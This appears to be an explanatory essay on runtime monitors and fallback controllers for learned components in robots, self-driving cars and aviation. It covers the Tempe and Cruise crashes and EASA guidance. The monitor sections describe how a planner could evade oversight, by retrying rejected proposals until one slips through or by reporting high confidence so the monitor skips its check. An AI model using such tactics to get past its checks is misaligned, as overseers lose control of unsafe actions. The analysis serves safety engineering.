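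Retraining can also weaken a pair that used to work well, even if it makes the learned component more accurate on average. When Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that detects attacks on computer networks, its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. But of the 170,603 test cases, it now got 784 wrong that it had previously got right. If the other component also failed on some of those cases, the pair would now miss them.

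### A pendulum, a rover and a delivery robot

Nesti and colleagues tried their system on two machines. The first was a pole that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm. A neural network with 769 parameters balanced the pole upright, with a simple conventional controller as the fallback. The monitor used two angles and two speeds to calculate an index that is 0 when the pole is upright and still, and 1 at the edge of a region from which the fallback should be able to recover. It switched to the fallback when the index reached 1 and back to the network when the index fell to 0.1.

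When someone pushed the pole hard, the network drove it towards falling over. The monitor switched to the fallback controller in time, and the fallback controller steadied the pole and returned control to the network. Calculating the index took less than half a microsecond. The round trip to the neural network took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available, so a larger network would have exceeded the limit.

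The guarantee requires predicting the next state, but this monitor checked only the current one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that they left the prediction out, because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. They never saw the pole fall because of the omission.

Their second machine was a rover in a corridor about two metres wide. A neural network chose its speed and direction, and a monitor measured distances with a laser scanner ten times a second. As the rover got closer to an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed first to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a human operator allowed it to continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 0.1 seconds. The researchers also simulated an attacker who doubled every command from the network. The rover began to weave, but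 the monitor slowed it near the walls, and the rover reached the end without a collision.

The researchers set the rover's distance limits by trial and error, and kept the side limits small to avoid constant false alarms in the narrow corridor. They describe individual runs but give no failure rate, so the experiment demonstrates the method without measuring its reliability.

Jäger and colleagues put more work into the recoverable region and measured the results more thoroughly. Their robot delivers parcels and must stay within one metre of its planned path. Before the robot sets off, a program divides its possible positions and headings into cells and proves, for each cell, whether a fallback controller would bring the robot back to the path without exceeding that limit. The program repeats this for bends of different sharpness, because the robot can recover from more positions on a gentle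 bend. The calculation takes about 100 minutes on a laptop for each fallback controller. While the robot is moving, the monitor only has to predict the robot's next position and look up the right cells.

In a simulation that used the same equations as the proofs, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path, even though the monitor checked only one step (0.05 seconds) ahead. They then repeated the test in a simulation with slipping wheels and on the real robot. The table shows the largest deviation on circular paths.

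| How far ahead the monitor looked | Simulation with wheel slip | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.3 m | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.2 m | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.8 m | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.5 m | 0.7 m |

The proofs were correct for an ideal robot, but a real one slips and takes time to respond. Having the monitor look further ahead compensated for this by making it intervene earlier, but the researchers found the necessary 0.75 seconds by experiment, not proof. At that setting, the fallback controllers took over 70 times on the real robot without a violation. By the rule of three, this shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 4% of such interventions would fail.

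In the final test, a neural network trained on recordings of manual driving drove the robot around an urban test track. The monitor's look-ahead time was now 0.6 seconds. In three runs the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres, and the fallback controllers took over about once per run, for around a second at most, so the network was in control nearly all the time. The monitor took an average of 0.03 milliseconds per decision and a maximum of 4.13, out of the 50 available.

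### Less trust instead of more evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make a general case for this kind of architecture in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They argue that engineers can rely on a critical component only if they understand its behavior almost completely, which is out of reach for learned components. They therefore recommend designing the system so that it requires as little trust in the learned component as possible, with simpler components, called guards, checking it from outside. Further guards can back up the first, as an emergency brake can back up a car's other checks. Nuclear power stations already protect their reactors with several layers of this kind.

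A rough calculation shows how much testing a guard can save. Suppose a learned planner does something dangerous once in 10,000 hours, and the guard fails to prevent a crash in one of every 100,000 such cases. The car then crashes for this reason once in a billion hours. Showing that directly would take about 3 billion hours of driving without such a crash. By the same rule of three, supporting the planner's figure takes about 30,000 hours of driving, and supporting the guard's takes about 300,000 staged emergencies. Proofs about the guard could replace some of the staged emergencies. The emergencies must resemble those the planner actually causes, because a guard that handles easy cases may fail in hard ones.

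*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, a later position paper by Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), contrasts the "safe use of AI" with "safe AI". Bloomfield and Rushby observe that as learned components take over more of a system, developers tend to focus on making the AI itself trustworthy, and they consider this the wrong priority. They want regulators to require or reward external monitoring, partitioning and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk uses. Zheng and colleagues take a similar view of vehicles and drones that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, and place a Simplex layer underneath the models.

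The argument is weakest on perception. A laser scanner can measure the distance to an obstacle without any learned component, but it can't tell a child from a large cardboard box. A guard that brakes hard for both will annoy passengers and may cause rear-end collisions. To tell them apart, the guard needs a learned detector, and then somebody has to justify trusting that detector. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* recommends keeping machine learning out of guards, because guards need more assurance than the learned sensor does, and learned parts might make them impossible to verify. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some guards will need learned perception, and ask that it differ from the perception in the main system.

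They conclude that developers should stop trying to make AI models safe in themselves and concentrate on using them safely. The calculation for the example car doesn't support choosing one over the other so sharply. A planner that makes a tenth as many dangerous mistakes reduces the crash rate as much as a guard that fails a tenth as often, provided the remaining mistakes are no harder for the guard to catch. A better planner also causes fewer emergency stops.

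## When does isolating the learned component fail?

The calculation for the example car assumed that its monitor misses one in 100,000 dangerous actions, a rate that applies to each action separately. Many learned planners propose another action when the monitor rejects one, and each new proposal gives the monitor another chance to make a mistake.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, calculated how repeated proposals raise the chance that a monitor admits an unsafe action. Suppose a monitor admits 5% of unsafe actions, and everything the planner proposes is unsafe. If the monitor's mistakes are independent, it admits at least one of n proposals with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.40 for 10 proposals and 0.92 for 50. This can happen without an attack on the monitor, because such planners normally retry after a rejection.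 At one miss in 100,000, fifty independent attempts would raise the example car's risk to about one in 2,000.

The risk of failure can be lower or higher if the monitor's mistakes aren't independent. If a monitor that misjudges each proposal 5% of the time is wrong about either all ten proposals or none of them, the risk stays at 5%. If it never misjudges more than one proposal in a set, the risk is 50% with ten proposals and 100% with twenty.

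### Approving a whole set of actions

To fix this, Wan and colleagues have the monitor work out which actions are safe without using the planner's proposals. In the example car, the monitor would list every level of braking or acceleration that leaves the car able to stop. The planner can then propose any action, any number of times, and the fallback controller takes over if the final choice is not on the list.

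The only mistake that now matters is a list that contains an unsafe action. If the chance of that is 1%, no planner can get an unsafe action through more than 1% of the time, because a correct list contains no unsafe actions. The limit can't be lower, because the worst possible planner would pick an unsafe action whenever the list contained one. The safety filters and shields described earlier already work with a set of permitted actions. The retry problem affects monitors that score one proposal at a time, for instance with a learned critic or a few simulated runs.

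Imprecise sensors shorten the list of actions the monitor allows. If a car travelling at 20 m/s estimates that it has 50 metres of free distance, but the true distance could be anywhere from 45 to 55, the monitor keeps only the actions that are safe at every distance in that range. Holding speed requires at least 45.3 metres, so the monitor removes that action, although it would have been safe at 50 metres. More precise sensors would let the monitor allow more actions without changing the guarantee.

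This step is ordinary arithmetic and adds no statistical risk. The only statistical risk is that the true situation falls outside the range, and this is easy to underestimate. If engineers give each of 13 measured quantities its own 95% range, and the errors are independent, all 13 ranges contain the true values only 51% of the time. Risk also accumulates over a journey. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a limit of one failure in a million checks guarantees only that the hourly risk is below 3.6%. Wan and colleagues therefore prefer ranges with a single guarantee for the whole journey.

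The safety guarantee needs several further conditions:

- The planner has no other route to the brakes and steering.
- The planner can't talk the monitor out of a check. If the monitor skips a calculation whenever the planner reports high confidence, a bad planner only has to report high confidence every time.
- Engineers have shown in advance that the fallback controller keeps the car safe from wherever the approved actions lead.
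- The error ranges hold whichever planner is driving. Ranges measured with a planner that keeps well away from parked cars may be wrong for one that drives close to them.

If all of this holds, the maker can retrain or replace the planner without redoing the safety argument. That would be valuable because a software update can invalidate much of the evidence from road mileage. A worse planner would cause more emergency stops but would not raise the guaranteed limit on risk.

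### Two situations that look alike

A monitor can approve the right set of actions only if its sensors tell it enough. Suppose the object on the road ahead is either an empty cardboard box or a crouching child, and driving on is acceptable only if it is a box. Let α be the probability that the monitor allows the car to drive on when the object is a child, and β the probability that it forbids this when the object is a box. The third quantity, δ, measures how well the sensors separate the two cases. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two cases give to any set of readings, so it is 0 if the readings are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Wan and colleagues prove that

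α + β + δ ≥ 1

The monitor's decision depends only on the readings, so the probability that it allows driving on is at most δ higher for a box than for a child. That probability is at most α for a child, so it is at most α + δ for a box. By definition, it is 1 − β for a box, so 1 − β ≤ α + δ.

If δ is 0.1 and α may be at most 0.01, β must be at least 0.89. A monitor that meets this limit for children will therefore stop the car needlessly for at least 89% of boxes. Reducing that to 5% with the same α would require sensors with a δ of at least 0.94.

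A better monitor can't overcome this, because the proof doesn't depend on how the monitor works. A thermal camera might help by raising δ. More readings might also help, but under a common model of sensor noise, the ceiling on δ grows only with the square root of their number. If a sensor responds to both objects in exactly the same way, no number of readings from it will separate them.

The car can also avoid having to tell a child from a box. It can slow to a speed that is safe in either case, or its makers can restrict it to roads where they can show there will be no children. The result rules out only a monitor that lets the car drive on for most boxes and stops it for nearly all children when the readings for the two barely differ.

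### A checked monitor with unchecked perception

Processing the sensor readings can reduce δ but never increase it. This matters when the monitor works from the pedestrian detector's list instead of from the sensors. If the detector misses a child, the list is the same as for an empty road, so δ is 0. A monitor that lets the car proceed on 99% of empty roads will then let it proceed towards 99% of the children the detector has missed. Even if engineers have proved the monitor's code correct, the learned component's errors still affect the monitor's decisions.

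Giving the monitor its own sensor helps, but sensors can fail together just as separately written programs do. Suppose the camera-based detector and a laser scanner each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If one encounter in 10,000 happens in spray too thick for either to work, they fail together at least a hundred times as often as they would if their misses were independent. Engineers call the spray a common cause, and a faulty map that both rely on can be one too.

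A car with several types of sensor may still have no backup for some tasks. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that lidar (laser scanning) supplies precise shapes, cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. A car with all three can cope with more conditions, but lidar and radar can't see colour, so neither can correct a camera that mistakes a red light for a green one.

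An extra sensor also adds false alarms if either sensor can trigger the brakes. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and brakes wrongly in one check out of a million, which causes a needless emergency stop about every 28 hours. If the planner makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, the car will brake needlessly about 360 times for each time the monitor correctly brakes. That many false alarms put pressure on developers to make the monitor less sensitive.

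### Tempe, 2018: braking withheld

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a human operator at the wheel struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software recorded.

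| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
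| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors first detected the pedestrian about 107 metres away. At 44 mph, the car could have stopped in less than 30 metres. But Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it never classified her as one. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road.

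The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or for a very abrupt change in braking. The software then withheld the brakes for one second, as designed, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give time to check the hazard or for the operator to take over, but the software did not alert her when it began. The car travelled about 19 metres during the delay. Afterwards, the software was allowed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown.

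The car hit the woman at 39 mph. If it had braked at a constant 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at about 18 mph, according to a rough calculation that ignores the time the brakes take to build up force.

Uber relied on the operator as its safeguard. She had been looking down for about five of the six seconds before the crash, and a television show was streaming on her phone account. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors.

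The Volvo also had a factory-installed automatic emergency brake that didn't depend on Uber's software. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for ranking competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its brake avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real brake might have done worse, but even a much less reliable one would have been better than none.

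The Tempe crash is weak evidence against runtime assurance, because Uber's car had no automatic component that could overrule the driving software. It does show how a maker can lose the protection of such a component through problems that no proof about the component would reveal, such as radar interference and a missing priority rule. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's automatic braking active, preserved an object's history when its classification changed, and let the software brake hard to reduce the impact of a collision it couldn't prevent.

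### San Francisco, 2023: a fallback that did harm

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her some 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

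The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise's lawyers, and Cruise (2024) published a heavily redacted version of the analysis. After a collision, the car's software estimated where the car had been hit. If the front had hit a person, the car made an emergency stop. After a side impact, which the software classed as less severe, it pulled over into the outermost lane. The software located the impact using the positions that the lidar had recorded just beforehand. The woman was so close to the car that the lidar detected only her raised leg, which was pointing towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car.

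A second error contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, so the software kept looking for a place to stop.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that caused the crash. The fallback worked as specified, so this was mainly a failure of validation. Its designers had an acceptable response for a person beside the car, but the software could not reliably detect that the woman was underneath it.

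Wan and colleagues' rule of choosing only actions that are safe in every situation the monitor can't exclude suggests a better design. Pulling over might be acceptable with a person beside the car but not with a person beneath it, while standing still would have been tolerable in both cases. Designers want the car to pull over because stopping in a traffic lane is also dangerous, but it could have waited before moving. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that a car that has probably just hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her should not move until a remote operator approves. He also points out that a "minimal risk condition", the industry's name for the state a fallback tries to reach, means only a stable stop and need not be the option with the least risk.

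The car had better information than its fallback used. A camera on the left side showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software never identified them. A much simpler check ended the dragging. Her body held back the car, so one wheel turned at a different rate from the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and stopped the car. Without that check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

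A similarly crude check had triggered the braking before the impact. By then, the software was no longer tracking the woman as a pedestrian, but it still detected something in the road and treated it as a possible person. Uber's software, by contrast, had treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. A monitor that stops the car for anything solid doesn't need to classify objects, but it raises more false alarms.

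Koopman and Exponent emphasize different moments in assessing whether the taxi should have hit her. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her if it had commanded the brakes when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, but concluded that a human driver probably could not have. Koopman focuses on earlier events. At 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, its predictions for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them, but its software checked only whether either would cross the taxi's path. The taxi had also accelerated while she crossed its lane, because a learned component predicted that she would be gone in time. A monitor that checks only for collisions with its own car would also have missed the predicted collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian.

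Exponent relied on data, documents and interviews supplied by Cruise. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. Video and recorded data support the sequence of events, although the blacked-out pages make it hard to judge the design behind it. The explanation also fits Cruise's November 2023 recall. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the collision-detection software was defective because it could make the car pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

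### End-to-end systems

Investigators could reconstruct both crashes because the software had recorded intermediate results such as "bicycle" and "side impact". In an end-to-end system, a single trained model covers the whole task from sensor data to driving decision, and it may never produce a list of objects. Without that list, if the car drives towards a child, nobody can look up whether the model failed to detect the child or predicted that the child would move. A monitor also has no list to compare with a laser scanner's readings. It can still check the model's path, but it needs its own perception to locate the obstacles.

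Companies have reasons to accept this. A conventional boundary between perception and planning discards information, so the planner might receive "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead" but not the fact that the pedestrian is looking at a phone. Engineers also have to write rules for trade-offs that are hard to put into words, such as how far to cross the centre line to give a cyclist more room. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, as saying that the older modular approach was much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla replaced its old code with an end-to-end design. The British company Wayve also trains one model for the whole driving task, and argues that this approach adapts more easily to new cities.

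Waymo used to have separate models for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights, but found that so many modules became unmaintainable as its service grew. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model whose parts train together and pass each other learned numerical codes, as in an end-to-end system. But the model also outputs explicit descriptions of objects, their attributes and the road layout, so that other software can check its decisions while the car is driving.

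These readable outputs can be checked, but the planner may not rely on them. Because the parts also communicate through learned codes, the model could list a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path based on something else. Elluswamy has also argued that an end-to-end network can produce readable outputs, such as a three-dimensional map of occupied space. The chip maker NVIDIA has released an open driving model, Alpamayo 1, which writes out its reasoning, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*. As with explanations of other networks, someone has to establish that the written reasons determined the action. A monitor avoids this problem if it uses the list of objects only to test whether the proposed path hits any of them, because the list then has to be accurate but doesn't have to explain the model's choice.

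### Parallel stacks and final checks

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described Alpamayo as trained "from camera-in to actuation-out", as reported in Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026). The version sold to car makers also runs a "parallel classical safety stack" beside the end-to-end system, according to Kani in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*. The trade site TechDefused reports that NVIDIA spent five to seven years on this second stack and that an evaluator selects which of the two is in control.

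This is close to a Simplex design, with the evaluator as the monitor and the classical stack as the fallback. NVIDIA describes the classical stack as fully traceable, but that can hardly be true of every part, because NVIDIA's diagram shows the stack doing its own perception, and finding pedestrians in camera images takes a learned detector in practice. If both stacks were trained on similar images, they may miss the same pedestrians. The classical stack's planning is easier to trace and check.

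Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, relies more on separating the sensors. It builds one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, each intended to support driving by itself. Mobileye argues that it can validate the two separately because their failure rates multiply, but this is true only to the extent that they fail independently. Thick spray, or an object that both systems handle badly, would make them fail together more often than the calculation assumes.

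Mobileye also checks planned manoeuvres against published formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. For a car following another at speed v, the minimum gap is

vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

where ρ is the response time, a the most the following car might accelerate during that time, b the braking it can be relied on to achieve afterwards, w the speed of the car in front and B the hardest that car might brake. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking of 6 and 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 23.9 metres. Any engineer can check this formula, and it applies equally well to a path from an end-to-end model. It still relies on perception to supply the position and speed of the car in front.

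Waymo also puts a final check behind its model. In its August 2026 post, the company calls this layer independent and non-negotiable, and says the layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. But the layer is "AI-based" and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. That goes against the advice to keep machine learning out of guards. In the December 2025 post, Waymo also describes one decoder that generates both the car's path and the signals for validating it. If the final check depends on those signals, one mistake in the shared model could affect both the path and the check. Waymo doesn't explain in either post how much of the layer's perception is separate.

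Waymo's evaluation has a similar dependency, because the simulator that tests the driving software and the "Critic" that grades it grew out of the same underlying model as the software itself. Waymo writes that without a good Critic the software risks "grading its own homework", and some of that risk remains when the Critic and the software share an underlying model. Crashes on real roads are a better check here because they happen whether or not the Critic detects the problem.

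### What each design has achieved on the road

Waymo has by far the strongest record of the five, with 95% fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than its human benchmark. A design with readable outputs and a final check can therefore work very well on the streets where Waymo operates. The record doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the check, or whether a pure end-to-end system with the same sensors would do worse.

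Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. His view is informative because Waymo has tried such systems, but he gives no figures for the comparison. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its long head start, and that rapid progress in AI could still prove Waymo wrong.

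NVIDIA points to the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which uses its software and performed best of the 49 models that Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating programme, tested in 2025. The rating covers crash protection and functions such as emergency braking and lane keeping, with a human driver in charge. It is good evidence about driver assistance but little evidence of how two complete driving stacks perform without a driver. Potter reported in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* in October 2026 that none of the European projects presented there was yet running as a full commercial driverless service.

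The published arguments for Tesla's and Wayve's designs are mostly about adaptability and scale. Tesla also publishes crash rates for its supervised driving system, but these measure the software and the driver together, because a human is supposed to watch the road and intervene. Mobileye's case for driverless cars rests largely on the calculation with two independent perception systems, which requires measuring how often both fail at once.

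An end-to-end design is hardest to verify when its software changes. If the maker of a modular car retrains only the planner, its earlier tests of the detector still count. Retraining a single end-to-end model can change both how the car sees and how it decides, so the maker has to test the whole system again unless an independent check limits the model's output. Regulators face the same difficulty, and Japan has proposed rules for end-to-end systems. For designs with a final check, the most useful figures would be how often it intervenes, how often it was right to intervene, and how many dangerous paths it let through.

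## How do aviation authorities treat learned components?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs in the EU. It has been working out what evidence it could accept for a learned component, which can't have DO-178C's trace from requirement to code. Its fullest finished guidance is Issue 2 of its AI concept paper, from March 2024. The paper centres on learning assurance, the planned, systematic work of showing that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to inputs that were not in its training data, and withstand disturbances.

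Engineers still write requirements for the whole system and trace them down to its components. Conventional tracing stops at the AI/ML constituent, EASA's term for one or more trained models together with the ordinary software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. For the models, reviewers examine the data, the training and the test results instead of low-level requirements and code.

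### The W-shaped process

Aviation engineers draw conventional development as a V. They work down from the system's requirements to the code, then back up from tests of small parts to tests of the whole. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which turns the drawing into a W:

1. Engineers write requirements for the learned constituent and define the conditions in which it has to work.
2. They collect, label and check the data.
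3. They choose a type of network and a training method, then train the model.
4. They test the trained model on data it has not seen.
5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and check that its behaviour has not changed.
6. They test the constituent against its requirements, and then the whole system.

The first V ends with a tested model on the developers' computers, and the second with a tested component on the aircraft. Developers usually repeat parts of the process many times, for instance when they find during testing that they need more data.

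### From airspace to training data

EASA sets objectives for these steps but leaves the methods open. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) worked out methods for seven of the objectives and applied them to PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its tables of advice. All six authors work at the German Aerospace Center, which also studied the tables, described earlier, that correct every entry such networks get wrong.

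The first document is a concept of operations, which describes the users, their tasks and typical scenarios, including some outside the system's limits. The next is the operational domain, a table of conditions for the whole system that covers fixed surroundings, the environment (such as weather and radio links) and moving things such as other aircraft. Engineers then break the system down into functions and identify which ones the networks perform.

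Finally, they refine the system's table into an operational design domain for the learned constituent. The car industry uses that term for the whole vehicle, but EASA reserves it for the constituent. Werner and colleagues add a group of conditions that come from other parts of the system, as well as columns for the distribution of the data and the sensor that supplies them. Some invented rows for a collision-avoidance network show the idea:

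| Condition | In or out | Range | Expected distribution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | In | 0–15 km | Mostly far away | Transponder signal |
| Own speed | In | 50–300 m/s | Mostly cruising speed | Airspeed sensor |
| Previous advice | In | Five kinds | Mostly "clear of conflict" | The system's memory |
| Other aircraft has no transponder | Out | – | – | – |

If a condition is out, the crew must either not use the system in that condition or switch it off. That is hard in the last row, because a glider without a transponder sends no signal to warn the crew. The method also treats any condition missing from the table as irrelevant, and developers have to check that assumption separately.

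The distribution column matters because a table of advice lists every combination once, while real encounters cluster in a few of them. A network that gets 1% of the entries wrong could be wrong much more or much less than 1% of the time in flight. If a correction table fixes every wrong entry, the distribution no longer matters, at least at the points the table covers. No table lists the right answer for every camera image, so the developers of a network that finds runways in images need to know the distribution.

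Werner and colleagues report that their operational design domain for PYCASX is more detailed than earlier ones for the same use. The extra detail doesn't establish that the domain is complete, and EASA relies on experts to review completeness. The researchers also say that their framework is not enough for a whole assurance case.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest draft, the agency calls the two domains a "proxy" for traceability. They are a weak proxy for the missing traceability because they can show that a network was operating in conditions its developers had planned for, but not that it gave the right answer.

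### Will the model work on new data?

EASA wants developers to record where their data came from, how accurate they are, who labelled them and how, and whether they cover the operational design domain. Developers also have to divide the data into three independent sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to choose between candidate networks, and the test set to measure the performance of the chosen network.

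A standard result in statistics shows why the test set has to be separate. Suppose the n test examples are independent of each other and come from the same distribution as real use. The chance that the true error rate is more than ε above the measured one is then at most

e^(−2nε²)

To be 95% sure that the true rate is no more than one percentage point above the measured rate, developers need about 15,000 examples. If they also use those examples to pick the best of 1,000 networks, the chance that this bound fails for at least one network is up to 1,000 times as large, so they need about 50,000 examples to stay 95% sure.

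EASA asks for limits of this kind, called generalisation bounds, which are reliable only if their assumptions hold. A landing camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 15,000 in about eight minutes, but these amount to far fewer than 15,000 independent examples, because they might show only a few approaches to one runway in the same weather. Werner and colleagues also stress that a bound holds only if the data in flight follow the distribution the developers assumed.

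A neural network with a low average error rate can still fail nearly always on a particular group of inputs. Developers therefore have to test robustness separately, by adding noise to the inputs and trying unusual conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal analysis of neural networks and runtime monitors among the methods that authorities may come to accept as evidence.

### Moving the model to the aircraft

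Developers train networks on powerful servers and often simplify them to fit an aircraft's computer. Suppose a collision-avoidance network scores two pieces of advice at 0.5012 and 0.5009. If the aircraft's computer rounds scores to the nearest 1/256, both become 0.5, and the system may choose different advice than the original network would.

EASA requires developers to document each conversion of the trained model and show that it has not degraded the model. If they later change the computer, they must determine which evidence to produce again. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that testing each piece of hardware and software separately can't establish that the installed model still matches the trained one, so the assembled constituent has to be tested.

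Developers must also be able to trace every version of the model back to its data and training run. If a network starts to miss aircraft at dusk, the records of this can help investigators find out whether someone removed the dusk images from the training set. However, they don't link any weight to a requirement.

### Authority and harm

EASA grades AI systems by how much authority people hand over to them. Issue 2 covers Levels 1 and 2, while EASA's (2026) summary for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities also includes Level 0. The last column applies each level to collision avoidance.

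| Level | Who decides and acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI analyses data in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Counting close encounters in old flight records |
| 1A | AI improves the information a person receives | Highlighting another aircraft on a display |
| 1B | AI helps a person to choose | Recommending a left turn |
| 2A | AI carries out fixed tasks, and a person can override it | Flying the turn unless the pilot intervenes |
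| 2B | AI and a person share a goal and divide the tasks as they go | Taking over the speed while the pilot steers |
| 3A | AI decides and acts, and a person can step in from a distance | Steering a drone, with an operator on call |
| 3B | AI decides and acts with nobody involved | Steering a drone that has no operator |

Aviation rates harm separately from these levels, on a scale from A to E, and both scales affect how much evidence an applicant needs. A drone over an empty sea might have full authority but little chance of hurting anyone, while bad advice to an airline pilot could contribute to a collision. EASA may allow a slight overlap between training and test sets for less critical uses, but it expects strict independence for more critical ones. Every applicant must complete the initial safety, security and ethics assessments in full.

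In Issue 2, EASA also limits learned constituents to level C or lower at first, and to level D if they use unsupervised learning (training on data without labels). It set these limits because the industry has little operating experience with the guidance and nobody has settled how to meet some of the hardest objectives at levels A and B.

The flight hours needed for testing suggest a similar limit. For large aircraft, the usual maximum is one major failure in 100,000 flight hours and one hazardous failure in 10 million. By the rule of three, testers need 300,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate the first rate and 30 million to demonstrate the second. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would accumulate the hours for the first in one year and for the second in a century. Level C, which corresponds to major failures, is therefore about the highest level at which counting failures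 could contribute much.

Collision-avoidance software on airliners is normally level B, so under the cap EASA would not yet accept the German PYCASX networks in that role, even with a table that corrects all their errors.

EASA also does not allow developers to lower the assurance level of anything inside a learned constituent. Conventional practice sometimes allows a lower level for one component if an independent component backs it up, much as the car industry can split a level D requirement between a planner and an emergency brake. Under Issue 2, a simple guard can still make an aircraft safer, but it doesn't reduce the evidence required for the network.

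### When the black box stays closed

EASA wants developers to open the black box "as much as practicable" and accepts that this may not be enough. It distinguishes between engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who need details of how the model works to find its errors and limits, and pilots, who need a few relevant facts in time to act on them. For example, "aircraft approaching from the left, position uncertain" is more useful to a pilot during a turn than a list of active neurons.

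The explanation also has to be correct. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heatmaps (also called saliency maps) as one possible technique. Some of these maps fail the random-weights test described earlier, so an applicant would first have to show that a heatmap reflects what the network has learned.

EASA also asks for monitoring and recording in service, so that the operator can detect inputs outside the operational design domain, notice falling performance and investigate accidents. It also asks for extra measures, which it calls safety risk mitigation, to address the risk that remains because people can't fully explain or verify the model. A runtime monitor with a fallback controller is one such measure.

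The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls black boxes unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude even a network that someone has compared with every entry in its table. The association's stronger objection is that an AI system may stop giving answers at the limits of its operational design domain, or make one up, without warning the crew. Fixing that doesn't always require a full explanation of the network, because a separate monitor can check whether the inputs are in range and warn the crew if they are not.

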